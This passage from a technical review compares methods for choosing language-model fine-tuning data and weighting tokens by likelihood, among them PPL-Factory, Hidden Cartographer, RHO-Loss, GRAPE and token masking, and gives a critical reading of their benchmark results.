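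Zhang and Gross support this with a small optimization problem. Let $P(s)$ be the distribution of scores in the full dataset, $Q(s)$ the distribution in the subset, and $u(s)$ the usefulness of an example with score $s$ at the given budget. They look for the $Q$ with the highest average usefulness, minus a penalty for departing from $P$ with strength $\lambda$. The solution is

$$Q^*(s) = \frac{P(s)\,e^{u(s)/\lambda}}{\int P(t)\,e^{u(t)/\lambda}\,dt}$$

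When $\lambda$ is very large, $Q^*$ equals $P$, so selection is random. When $\lambda$ is small, the subset concentrates on the most useful scores. We can't use the formula to predict which scores those are, because $u$ is an input that nobody has measured directly. The choice of easy examples for large budgets and medium-difficulty ones for small budgets comes from experiments.

The table shows accuracy in percent after training on 10% of the data. The middle and high columns follow Ankner and colleagues' method of taking the examples nearest the median and at the top of the perplexity ranking, respectively.

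| Model and test | Random | Middle perplexity | High perplexity | PPL-Factory | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, GSM8K | 35.94 | 34.95 | 31.92 | 36.32 | 39.88 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 62.55 | 59.89 | 59.89 | 62.77 | 61.87 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 64.67 | 65.13 | 58.76 | 67.25 | 71.42 |
| 1B, MATH | 19.8 | 20.4 | 21.0 | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| 3B, MATH | 28.8 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 32.0 | 27.2 |
| 8B, MATH | 35.2 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 36.2 |

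On GSM8K, training on high-perplexity examples gave accuracy 3 to 6 points lower than training on a random subset, for all three models. On MATH, high-perplexity examples did about as well as random ones and better than middle-perplexity ones, by 4.8 points for the 3B model. Whether a selection rule helps or hurts can therefore depend on the dataset, even with the same model.

PPL-Factory beat random selection in all six rows, but often by very little. For the 3B model on GSM8K, the difference was three questions out of 1,319. Zhang and Gross point out that this model was more accurate when fine-tuned on the 10% of the data selected by PPL-Factory than on all of it, by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 4.8 on MATH. A random 10% also beat the full dataset, by 0.7 and 1.6 points, so some of that advantage doesn't come from selecting by perplexity.

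Scoring the reasoning and the answer separately also made a small difference. With the 1B model and 10% of GSM8K, the ordinary likelihood score over the whole response gave 35.25%, slightly worse than random selection at 35.94%. Scoring only the reasoning gave 36.01%, only the answer 34.72%, and the combination 36.32%.

Selecting examples by perplexity mattered even less for running text. After training on 10% of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the 8B model had a validation perplexity of 6.31 with PPL-Factory, 6.34 with middle-perplexity blocks, 6.37 with random blocks and 6.40 with the highest-perplexity blocks. Training on the full dataset gave 5.90, much lower than with any subset.

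There is some evidence for choosing easy examples at even smaller budgets. *Data Whisperer* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) puts about ten random training examples in a prompt as demonstrations and asks the model to answer about five other questions. It scores each demonstration by the accuracy of the answers, weighted by how much attention the model pays to that demonstration, and averages the scores over many prompts. It then chooses data using these averages, without computing perplexity.

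They then used another model, GPT-4o mini, to measure the perplexity of the chosen examples. On GSM8K, biomedical questions and dialogue summaries, the 1% of examples their method ranked best had lower perplexity than the dataset as a whole. This fits the perceptron theory, in which easy examples are best when data are scarce. But the researchers measured perplexity only after choosing the examples, so low perplexity may be a side effect of picking clear demonstrations. They didn't test this by training a model on the lowest-perplexity 1%.

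### Learnable examples in medicine, law and finance

A frozen model can't show which examples the model learns during fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues measured this for LLaMA-2-7B by computing confidence and variability over five epochs. In a test on medical questions, reported in October 2026, they split the map of confidence and variability into four regions and fine-tuned the model separately on a subset from each, equal to 15% of the full pool. One region gave the best results, but they show the comparison as shading on a map, without accuracy figures, so it's hard to tell how large the advantage was.

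Their method, Hidden Cartographer, ranks examples with a formula meant to pick out this kind of data. It rescales confidence and variability so that each runs from 0 to 1 within the pool, which gives $\tilde{C}$ and $\tilde{V}$. With $C_{\text{med}}$ and $V_{\text{med}}$ as the medians of the rescaled values, the score is

$$\text{score} = 0.5\,\tilde{C} + 0.5\,\tilde{V} - 0.2\left(|\tilde{C} - C_{\text{med}}| + |\tilde{V} - V_{\text{med}}|\right)$$

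If the pool contained only responses A, B and C from the checkpoint table in the first section, the easy response A would score 0.51, the ambiguous response B 0.66 and the hard response C −0.16. B ranks first because the model learned it during training.

The last term is too weak a penalty to exclude extreme examples. Qin and colleagues prove that the score always rises with confidence and with variability, by 0.3 per unit above the median and 0.7 below it. The rule still avoids choosing only very easy examples, because an example can't have extremely high confidence and high variability at once. A response with a confidence of 0.95 has a variability of at most 0.22. In the medical test, giving more weight to confidence filled the subset with examples that the model already knew, and accuracy fell. Giving more weight to variability also lowered accuracy.

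The formula needs the correct response to every example, and in medicine or law an expert may have to write it. Hidden Cartographer reduces this work by predicting the scores from the questions alone:

1. Experts answer a random 5% of the questions.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model on these examples, saves a checkpoint after each epoch, and computes their confidence and variability.
3. A small network learns to predict both values from the model's hidden state at the end of the question, which is the list of numbers the last layer produces there.
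4. The network predicts both values for the unanswered questions, and experts answer the 5% of the pool with the highest predicted scores.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 until the experts have answered 30% of the pool (20% in law), computes exact scores for these examples, and trains on the better half.

With only the first 5% answered, the correlation between predicted and true confidence was about 0.8 in all three fields. For variability, it ranged from 0.55 in finance to 0.68 in medicine and law. The network can predict the probability of an answer it has never seen, perhaps partly because each pool mixes several tasks. The medical pool, for example, has about 42,000 yes/no/maybe questions and about 39,000 multiple-choice ones, so a network that recognized only the type of question could already predict some of the difference in confidence.

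The final subsets contained 15% of the pool in medicine and finance and 10% in law. Accuracies are percentages averaged over each field's tests. Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Qwen2-7B.

| Model and field | Before fine-tuning | Random subset | Hidden Cartographer | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, medicine | 35.04 | 48.63 | 51.54 | 53.10 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, law | 32.53 | 35.43 | 44.65 | 34.20 |
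| LLaMA-2-7B, finance | 36.80 | 74.56 | 77.86 | 58.64 |
| Qwen2-7B, medicine | 53.41 | 63.04 | 63.58 | 64.93 |
| Qwen2-7B, law | 39.93 | 53.47 | 59.27 | 54.13 |
| Qwen2-7B, finance | 68.90 | 76.16 | 78.80 | 79.95 |

Hidden Cartographer beat random selection in all six rows. For LLaMA-2-7B, the gains were 3 to 9 points, several times the spread between random seeds, which was below 0.7 points.

The comparison with the full dataset is less reliable. In finance, LLaMA-2-7B did 19 points worse with all the data than with the selected 15%, but it also did 16 points worse than with a random 15%. Most of that 16-point gap comes from one test of sentiment in financial news, on which the model scored 38% after training on everything and 78% after training on the random subset. With Qwen2-7B, the full dataset worked best in finance. So the LLaMA-2-7B result is probably due to a problem with that model's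 full training run, and isn't good evidence that the other 85% of the data was harmful.

The gain in law also comes mainly from one test. LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy in classifying legal cases rose from 41.8% with a random subset to 66.8% with the subset the method picked, while its accuracy in detecting legal events stayed at 42.8%. The pattern was the same for Qwen2-7B. One possible reason is that the method picked a larger share of case-classification examples than a random draw would.

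Qin and colleagues also replaced parts of the method to see what each contributes. If experts answer a random 30% of the medical questions and the developer then keeps the better half by exact score, accuracy is 51.02%. Using the hidden-state predictor to choose the 30% adds only half a point, so most of the gain comes from the exact ranking. The same is true in law, but in finance the predictor contributes about 2.4 of the 3.3 points gained.

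These results are closer to the classifier experiments than they may appear, because most responses are an option letter, a yes or no, or a short label. For a one-letter answer, the likelihood score is the probability of the correct option. Style, length and arbitrary wording, which complicate scoring free text, have little effect here.

### Separating learnable examples from noisy ones

High variability can identify an example that the model is learning, but only after a training run. Another method tests whether a response becomes more likely after the model learns from a small set of trusted examples. If it does, the response is probably consistent with what the developer wants to teach, since a wrong answer should stay unlikely.

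Mindermann and colleagues (2022) introduced this idea as RHO-Loss, short for reducible holdout loss. They train a second model on the trusted set $H$, called the holdout set, and score each example by the difference between two losses:

$$\text{score}(x, y) = \log\frac{1}{p_{\text{current}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{1}{p_{H}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the current model gives response A a likelihood of 0.80 and the model trained on the holdout set gives it 0.85. The loss per token falls from 0.22 to 0.16, so the score is 0.06. Response B's likelihood rises from 0.36 to 0.84, which gives a score of 0.85. Response C's likelihood rises from 0.20 to 0.21, which gives a score of 0.05. A and C both rank at the bottom by this score, because the model has little to learn from A and can't learn C from good data. A perplexity ranking would put them at opposite ends.

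The justification comes from Bayes' rule. Let $D$ be the data that the model has already trained on. Then, assuming that the examples are conditionally independent,

$$\log p(H \mid D, (x,y)) - \log p(H \mid D) = \log p(y \mid x, D, H) - \log p(y \mid x, D)$$

The left side is how much training on the example would raise the probability of the holdout set. The right side is how much training on the holdout set would raise the probability of the example. The two are equal, so a developer can estimate the value of thousands of examples by training once on the holdout set instead of once per example. The equality is exact for ideal Bayesian learning, which gradient descent only approximates. RHO-Loss adds another approximation by training the second model on $H$ without $D$.

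Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, score each candidate example without training a second model. They put the three most similar holdout examples in the prompt and measure how much this lowers the loss on the candidate's response. Then they rescale the scores within each training batch to weights between 0 and 1 and multiply each example's gradient by its weight, so low-scoring examples count less but are not dropped.

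GPT-4o judged which of two models' responses was closer to the target response. Weighted training won between 71% and 85% of comparisons with ordinary training, across four models and two datasets. It won about half of its comparisons with RHO-Loss, but added only 1.5% to the training time, while RHO-Loss added 10%. Removing low-scoring examples worked less well than weighting them. A model trained on the top quarter won 49% of comparisons with the weighted model, while models trained on the top half or top tenth won about 40%.

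In their best test of noise, Zhang and colleagues corrupted 40% of the GSM8K training examples by deleting or shuffling reasoning steps, or by replacing them with a weaker model's reasoning. Weighted training on this data was nearly as accurate as training on the original data.

The other results may reflect topic more than difficulty. In one dataset, the holdout questions were about sport, while most of the training data covered other subjects. The score gave the highest weights to sport questions. That helps if the model will answer questions about sport, but it doesn't show that the other examples were noisy or too hard. The method also needs a trusted holdout set, which had 1,000 to 10,000 examples in the main experiments.

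### Training the easy and hard parts differently

Selection methods assume that a developer must either keep a hard example or drop it. Another option is to rewrite its response. Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity-aware fine-tuning*, did this for three models of about 3 billion parameters. They split multiple-choice questions into easy, medium and hard groups by the **entropy** of the model's answer token,

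$$h = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads it over many.

Unlike the likelihood score, entropy doesn't depend on the answer in the dataset, so a developer can compute it without knowing the correct answer. However, it doesn't reveal confident mistakes. For the earlier model that was nearly sure that Australia's capital is Sydney, the question is hard by the likelihood score of "Canberra" but easy by entropy. The request for a cat's name is hard by both measures.

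Goncharov and colleagues checked how well entropy predicts errors. Given one question that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the wrong one had the higher entropy about 73% of the time. They then fine-tuned each model for five epochs on the easy and medium questions with their bare answers, and for another five on the hard questions with reasoning that larger models had written. Here are the results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from 14 fields:

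| Training | Qwen2.5 3B accuracy | Tokens processed | Phi-4-mini accuracy | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers for all questions | 0.42 | 29,000 | 0.55 | 27,000 |
| Reasoning for all questions | 0.49 | 1,970,000 | 0.63 | 1,510,000 |
| Reasoning for hard questions only | 0.50 | 399,000 | 0.60 | 268,000 |
| Reasoning for easy and medium questions only | 0.47 | 1,500,000 | 0.58 | 1,200,000 |

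Adding reasoning to only the hard questions gave about the same accuracy as adding it to all of them, with roughly a fifth of the tokens. It also did better than adding reasoning to the easy and medium questions, which is evidence that the split mattered. A stronger test would add reasoning to a random third of the questions to see whether that worked as well.

On GSM8K, whether responses included reasoning mattered far more than the choice of questions. The two models tested reached accuracies of 13% and 19% when trained on bare answers, 79% and 89% when every response included reasoning, and 82% and 89% with the entropy split. Splitting by the loss on the correct answer instead worked about as well for Qwen2.5 3B but worse for Phi-4-mini.

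### Random selection as the baseline

A selection method is worth using only if it beats a random subset of the same size. Zhang and Gross note that many methods can do worse than random sampling when the budget is very small, citing a 2025 paper by Xia, Yu and colleagues subtitled *Random Selection Is Almost All You Need*.

The Hidden Cartographer experiments include a large test of this, although that wasn't their main purpose. Qin and colleagues compared 12 other selection methods with a random subset, using two models in three fields. The methods had higher average accuracy than random selection in only 12 of the 72 comparisons. In finance with LLaMA-2-7B, all 12 methods did worse than random selection.

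The test was unfair to eight of these methods, which need the response to each example. Qin and colleagues made them score responses that the model had generated, because in their set-up experts hadn't yet written the real ones. When they repeated the test in medicine with the correct responses for four of the methods, average accuracy rose from 34.0–48.0% to 49.2–50.3%. That was still less than two points above the 48.6% from a random subset.

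Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with the EL2N score, which is higher for examples with larger prediction errors. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 1% of GSM8K gave 60.2% with the highest-scoring examples and 57.0% with random ones. In the same comparison on dialogue summaries, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, the highest-scoring examples gave 23.1 and random ones gave 31.7. Computing the scores took slightly longer than fine-tuning on the whole dataset, because EL2N needs a model that has already trained on it. Their own method took between 3% and 25% of that time.

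In *Low-Confidence Gold*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) use "confidence" in a different sense. They group Alpaca's instructions into clusters by topic, train a small classifier to predict each instruction's cluster, and keep the instructions the classifier is least confident about. The classifier's confidence indicates how typical an instruction is of its cluster, not the probability a language model assigns to the response.

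The paper is still useful here because it includes a perplexity baseline. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Mistral 7B fine-tuned on 6,000 examples scored 4.31 out of 10 with random selection, 4.35 with selection by perplexity and 5.09 with the best version of the new method. Training on all 52,000 examples gave 4.02. Selecting by perplexity was therefore barely better than selecting at random. The results for Llama 3 8B are less reliable because its random-baseline scores on the other four benchmarks are identical to Mistral's, which is almost certainly a copying error.

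### Why the results disagree

Easy examples work well when the share of data kept is either very small or large. At 1% of GSM8K, a developer has 75 examples, and typical ones probably teach the most about the task. At 60% to 90%, keeping the easiest examples discards a small group of the hardest, many of which may be errors. Examples from the middle of the ranking work best somewhere between these shares. In one set of results for Llama 3.1 8B, training on the middle 5% of GSM8K gave 67.7% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for a random 5%, but at 10% the lead was less than a point.

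Selecting examples can help most where a random subset does much worse than the full dataset. Llama 3.1 8B scores 6.8 points lower on GSM8K when fine-tuned on a random 10% of the data than on all of it, and PPL-Factory recovers 2.6 of those points. The 3B model does slightly better with a random 10% than with all the data, so there is no shortfall to recover. The kind of response also matters, because an unusual style can lower the likelihood of a long worked solution but not of a one-letter answer.

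Qin and colleagues got smaller gains with Qwen2-7B than with LLaMA-2-7B in all three fields, and in medicine the lead over random selection shrank from 2.9 points to 0.5. Qwen2-7B was better at these tests before fine-tuning, so it may have had less to learn from any subset. Model size had no clear effect in PPL-Factory's results. On GSM8K, middle-perplexity examples did better than high-perplexity ones for the 1B and 8B models and tied with them for the 3B model. On MATH, the 3B model had the largest gap in favor of high-perplexity examples. Each model also does its own scoring, so the "hardest 10%" of GSM8K differs from model to model.

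PPL-Factory draws at random from a band to keep the subset varied, but it also changes the score, so its lead over the plain middle rule doesn't show how much diversity contributes. The comparison by Jia and colleagues has the same problem, because their method both updates the IFD scores before each epoch and favours responses with distinctive phrases. It averaged 58.7% on Alpaca, compared with 55.2% for IFD alone.

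The MATH test has 500 questions, so an accuracy near 29% has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of questions alone. Training with different random seeds adds more variation. Zhang and Gross describe their results as averages over three or five runs, but every MATH and GSM8K accuracy in the table above corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. Averaged counts would rarely all be whole numbers, so these results are probably from single runs.

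The paper also gives a second set of GSM8K results for the 8B model at 10%, and these do look like averages. PPL-Factory scores 70.24% in this set and 67.25% in the first, while random selection scores 65.67% and 64.67%. PPL-Factory's score differs by 2.99 points between the two sets, which is more than its 2.58-point lead over random selection in the first.

Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. The second set includes rival methods whose scores almost exactly match those Wang and colleagues reported for Llama 3 8B, but PPL-Factory used the later Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues also trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. In their experiments, training on a random 10% of GSM8K gave 69.66%, which is higher than PPL-Factory's 67.25% and close to its 70.24%.

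## Choosing between likely and unlikely responses to the same prompt

Ranking whole examples by perplexity compares responses to different prompts, so a response can have a low likelihood score because the question is hard or because it answers an easy question in an unusual way. Comparing only responses to the same prompt separates these two causes. Suppose a dataset has three correct solutions to a geometry problem, with likelihood scores of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70, and three to an arithmetic problem, with scores of 0.80, 0.88 and 0.92. Keeping the most likely half of the six solutions would leave only arithmetic, while keeping the most likely solution to each problem would leave both problems in the training data.

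Any difference in score between responses to the same prompt must come from differences in the responses, such as their style, length, method or mistakes. If the developer first removes wrong answers, the score mostly measures how familiar the model is with each response's way of answering.

### GRAPE: training on the likeliest response

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, built a selection method called GRAPE on this idea. They reason that a fine-tuning set is tiny next to the pretraining data, so responses far from anything the model would write can distort what it has learned and make it forget. The method has three steps:

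1. The developer collects several good responses to each instruction, either from existing datasets that reuse the same instructions or by sampling other language models.
2. The model that is about to be fine-tuned computes the probability of each response given the instruction, which takes one forward pass per response.
3. The developer keeps the response with the highest probability for each instruction and fine-tunes in the usual way.

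Two models can therefore get different training sets from the same pool. As written, the rule uses the probability of the whole response, so it favours short answers unless the developer averages over tokens.

The first experiment used UltraInteract, a set of about 80,800 coding, mathematics and logic questions with more than 280,000 step-by-step responses. The researchers sampled six other models to get roughly ten times as many responses per question, then filtered them by their answers. GRAPE kept as many responses to each question as the original dataset had. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over nine scores on coding and mathematics tests:

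| Training responses | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 32.7 | 36.8 | 20.3 | 45.1 |
| All from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model sampled | 32.7 | 38.8 | 18.9 | 42.9 |
| Three times as many, chosen at random | 32.7 | 31.7 | 19.0 | 39.4 |
| Likeliest (GRAPE) | 36.3 | 41.5 | 24.1 | 56.7 |

GRAPE did best with all four models, but some of the gaps are hard to interpret. For Llama 3.1 8B, almost a third of the gap between GRAPE and the tripled dataset comes from one of the nine scores, for solving competition mathematics by writing programs. The model scored 39.2% there with GRAPE and 11.2% with the tripled data, so the extra responses may have taught it the wrong format for that test. For Qwen2.5 7B, two of the scores in the first row are identical to those of Llama 3.2 3B, probably because of a copying error. Without that benchmark,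 GRAPE's lead over the original dataset falls from 11.6 points to 7.4.

The second experiment included the missing baselines, a random response and the least likely one. It used the published training data of two open language model projects, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, which have many instructions in common. About 350,400 instructions had at least two different responses, for a total of 1.03 million responses. The scores are averages over six measures of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, coding and open-ended instruction following.

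| Training responses | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 350,400 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| Random | 350,400 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Likeliest (GRAPE) | 350,400 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| All responses to these instructions | 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
| All available data | 1.58 million | 33.2 | 26.9 | 42.4 |

The paper's results table labels the first row "Highest", which must be a mistake, because the text describes a lowest-probability baseline and GRAPE itself selects the highest-probability responses.

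For all three models, random responses gave scores 2 to 4 points higher than the least likely responses and 2 to 4 points lower than the most likely ones. The choice of response mattered most on tasks where the model writes out a solution. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on competition mathematics was 22.9% with the least likely responses, 27.9% with random ones and 32.1% with the most likely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three scores were within 1.4 points of each other.

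Zhang and colleagues also plot the training loss for Llama 3.1 8B, which is lowest for the most likely responses and highest for the least likely ones. This is weak evidence that the model learns more from likely responses, because the loss is the negative log of the same probabilities used to sort the responses. The curves show only that the order persists during training.

GRAPE can also choose among responses from a single model. For each instruction in another dataset, the researchers sampled ten responses from Qwen2.5 72B and trained Mistral 7B on the most likely one. The resulting model's win rate on open-ended answers was 33.1%, against 24.3% for a model trained on an existing set of Qwen2.5 72B responses. When corrected for answer length, the rates were 28.1% and 25.8%, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers.

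### Why plain perplexity can misjudge familiarity

Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, agree that a model learns best from familiar responses, but argue that perplexity is a poor measure of familiarity. They define the familiarity of a response $\hat{y}$ as its average similarity to the responses $y$ that the model would write itself:

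$$F(\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,\text{sim}(y, \hat{y})\,\right]$$

If the similarity is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, $F$ is the probability of $\hat{y}$. Suppose a model answers "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The capital is Paris" 20% of the time. The last answer has a familiarity of 0.2 if similarity is measured by exact matching, but close to 1 if it is measured by meaning.

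A response can also have low perplexity even if the model is unlikely to write it. On commonsense questions, Ren and colleagues found that Mistral 7B assigned lower perplexity to deliberately redundant responses (4.9) than to direct answers from GPT-4o (5.6), although the model is unlikely to write so redundantly. Repetition lowers perplexity because it makes later tokens easy to predict.

In their alternative, **self-aligned perplexity**, the target model first answers a few dozen questions. To score a candidate response to one question, the researchers show the model its own answer to a different question, instruct it to follow that style, and compute the candidate's perplexity. Using a different question keeps the model from copying the answer. Responses in an unfamiliar style then get higher perplexity.

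The researchers use this score to choose between methods of producing data, such as asking Claude for direct answers or for step-by-step solutions. With Mistral 7B on GSM8K, Claude's direct answers had lower plain perplexity than its step-by-step solutions (1.96 against 2.09), but training on the step-by-step solutions gave higher accuracy (62.7% against 59.2%). Self-aligned perplexity was lower for the step-by-step solutions (2.26 against 2.45), which matches the accuracy ranking.

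The average gain was small. Across 16 datasets and three models, the chosen method gave 64.19% accuracy, compared with 62.97% for the average method and about 63.5% for always using Claude's direct answers. On tasks where increasing the training examples from 100 to 1,000 raised accuracy by at least 30%, the lead over the average method grew to 3.5 points. When more data hardly helps, the choice of response has little effect. The experiments don't test whether the score can be used to pick the best response to an individual question.

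### Masking the tokens a model does not expect

The tokens in a response are rarely all unexpected. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) examines single tokens and how fine-tuning on one task affects others. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on short Python problems (MBPP) or competition mathematics (MATH), using four kinds of response, including the dataset's human-written solutions, the model's rephrasings of those solutions, and correct answers kept from 32 the model wrote for each problem.

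The fourth kind was the human solution with **selective token masking**. The model being fine-tuned first scores every token, and the loss then excludes the 20% to 24% with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning a probability below 0.4.

The table gives the change in accuracy as a percentage of the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. "Other tasks" is an average over school mathematics, science questions, database queries and whichever of MBPP and MATH was not used for fine-tuning.

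| Training responses | MBPP itself | Other tasks after MBPP | MATH itself | Other tasks after MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | −2.2 | −34.7 | −17.8 | −14.1 |
| Rephrased by the model | −9.6 | −5.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Written by the model, correct only | +1.6 | +3.1 | +9.6 | +0.3 |
| Human-written, with masking | +3.2 | −0.2 | +6.4 | −0.3 |

On MBPP, the average perplexity was 4.83 for human solutions, 1.69 for rephrased ones and 1.16 for the model's own, and lower perplexity was associated with less forgetting. Masking nearly eliminated the forgetting without requiring new responses. Masking took minutes, while generating the model's own answers took 17 hours for MBPP and at least two days for MATH.

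The unmasked baseline did badly partly because of its learning rate. Training on human solutions made the model worse at the task it was trained on, but Wu and colleagues found that a learning rate 200 times smaller mostly fixed this. Llama 3 8B then gained 1.3% on MBPP and lost 1.6% on other tasks, compared with gains of 2.2% and 1.4% with masking. The gap between training with and without masking on other tasks shrank from 35 percentage points to three.

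An experiment with the smaller Gemma 2 2B also suggests that the settings were harsh. Without masking, the model's performance on other tasks fell by 38.2%. Masking a random quarter of the tokens reduced the drop to 8.6%, while masking the quarter with the highest perplexity produced a 0.4% gain. So most of the benefit came from training on fewer tokens, though masking the unexpected ones worked best. Masking only tokens with a probability below 0.001, about 6% of the total, left a drop of 2.9%.

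The researchers attribute the effect to the size of the weight changes. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small set of adjustments to add to them. For Llama 3 8B on MBPP, the norm of these adjustments was 17.75 with human solutions, 6.53 with the model's own solutions and 0.55 with masking. This fits the factor $1-p$ in the gradient, which is largest for improbable tokens.

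The size of the change can't be the whole explanation. For Gemma 2 2B, human and rephrased solutions produced almost the same norm (5.69 and 5.78), but the losses on other tasks were 38.2% and 3.2%, respectively. In another test, standard regularization held the norm to 0.54 during unmasked training of Llama 3 8B, and the model still lost 11.2% on other tasks. A penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions worked almost as well as masking, with a loss of 0.2% on other tasks and a gain of 2.2% on MBPP. These tests would hardly show one drawback of masking, which is that a token the model doesn't expect may be the fact the example was meant to teach.

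### Weighting tokens by their probability

Masking either counts a token fully or ignores it. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, instead change the loss function so that a token's influence depends smoothly on its probability. They replace $-\log p$ with

$$f^{\alpha}(p) = \frac{1-p^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the usual $-\log p$. With $\alpha = 1$ it is $1-p$, which has the same gradient as $-p$. The size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is

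$$W(p) = p^{\alpha}(1-p)$$

The usual loss gives the familiar $1-p$, and $-p$ gives $p(1-p)$, so changing the loss from one to the other multiplies every token's gradient by the token's own probability:

| Token's probability | Weight with $-\log p$ | Weight with $-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

In the less likely of the two four-token responses in the first section, the token with probability 0.1 supplies 41% of the total weight under $-\log p$ and 12% under $-p$. Training with $-p$ keeps every example, but the model learns much less from tokens to which it assigns low probability.

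Which loss works better depends on how well the model already predicts the training data. Li and colleagues measure this by the average probability the model gives the training tokens before fine-tuning. They compared the two losses on mathematics, medical questions and "figfont" puzzles, which use text art that hardly occurs in pretraining data. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over each subject's tests:

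| Task and model | Average token probability before training | $-\log p$ | $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.50 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | about 0.50 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5 7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

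In mathematics, $-p$ was clearly better than the usual loss. Restricting the usual loss to tokens with a probability of at least 0.2, a milder form of token masking, also helped and gave 10.3% and 38.2% for the two models. In medicine the losses were about equal. On the puzzles, $-p$ failed completely because its gradient at a probability of 0.01 is 100 times smaller than the usual one, as the table of weights shows, so the model barely starts to learn.

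Model size had a similar effect when the data stayed the same. For general instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 models, $-\log p$ gave better results at 3 billion parameters and $-p$ at 14 billion. In mathematics, the advantage of $-p$ grew as model size increased from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters.

A high average probability doesn't mean the model can already do the task. Llama 3.1 8B gave the mathematics training tokens an average probability of 0.76, but before fine-tuning it solved fewer than 1% of the test problems.

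### The risk of narrowing

Most prompts have many good answers, and choosing the most likely one can remove that variety. In the earlier example, a model spreads its probability over 100 names for a cat. If it slightly prefers "Luna", a rule that keeps the most likely response picks "Luna" whenever it is in the pool, and fine-tuning then makes that name even more likely. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) shows that standard fine-tuning is equivalent to matching a target distribution that gives the observed token probability 1 and every other token 0. If the dataset has only one name per prompt, the target for all the other names is therefore zero.

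Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, published in June 2026, studied training on several responses to each prompt. They treat the training loss as an estimate of the model's average loss on all possible prompts and responses. With $N$ prompts and $K$ random responses to each, the variance of this estimate is

$$\frac{V_x}{N} + \frac{V_{y|x}}{NK}$$

Here $V_x$ measures how much the loss differs between prompts, and $V_{y|x}$ how much it differs between responses to the same prompt. Extra responses reduce only the second term. If a new prompt costs $C_p$ and a new response $C_r$, the best number of responses per prompt for a fixed budget is

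$$K^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{y|x}}{V_x} \cdot \frac{C_p}{C_r}}$$

If prompts cost ten times as much as responses, the formula gives about 3.3 responses per prompt for a set of competitive programming problems, where the variance ratio was 1.10, and 1.1 for a set of dialogues, where the ratio was 0.12. Using two random responses instead of one lowered the loss on unseen responses by 10.1% on the programming problems and 1.8% on the dialogues.

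The second response also doubles the number of training examples, which probably accounts for much of the gain. In a controlled test with four examples per task instead of one, the loss fell from 1.691 to 1.616 when the four responses were distinct and to 1.630 when they were near-duplicates. Variety therefore accounted for 0.014 of the 0.075 reduction.

Amin and colleagues also proved that keeping the responses a reward model (a model that rates answers) scores highest can introduce a bias that a larger pool does not remove. If one kind of answer dominates the top scores, selection converges on it. In their experiments, reward-based selection gave the highest reward, but the least varied outputs and the worst fit to unseen responses. They didn't test selection by likelihood, but the same argument should apply to it wherever one style is the most likely for most prompts.

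In GRAPE, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on solutions written by another fine-tuned copy of the same model, which should be about as familiar as responses can be. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy in the UltraInteract tests fell from 36.8% with the original responses to 29.4%. They attribute the drop to a lack of diversity. Wu and colleagues got good results from training on a model's own answers, but they checked every answer against the correct one and compared the results with training on human-written solutions, not on solutions from stronger models.

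More varied training data can help on one test and hurt on another. Ren and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 6,000 examples, pooled from six ways of generating responses. On a test of using software tools, the model scored 49.0%, compared with 54.7% after training on 1,000 examples from the best single method. On a commonsense test, the combined data was better, at 73.8% against 71.8%.

### What a model can learn from responses it expects

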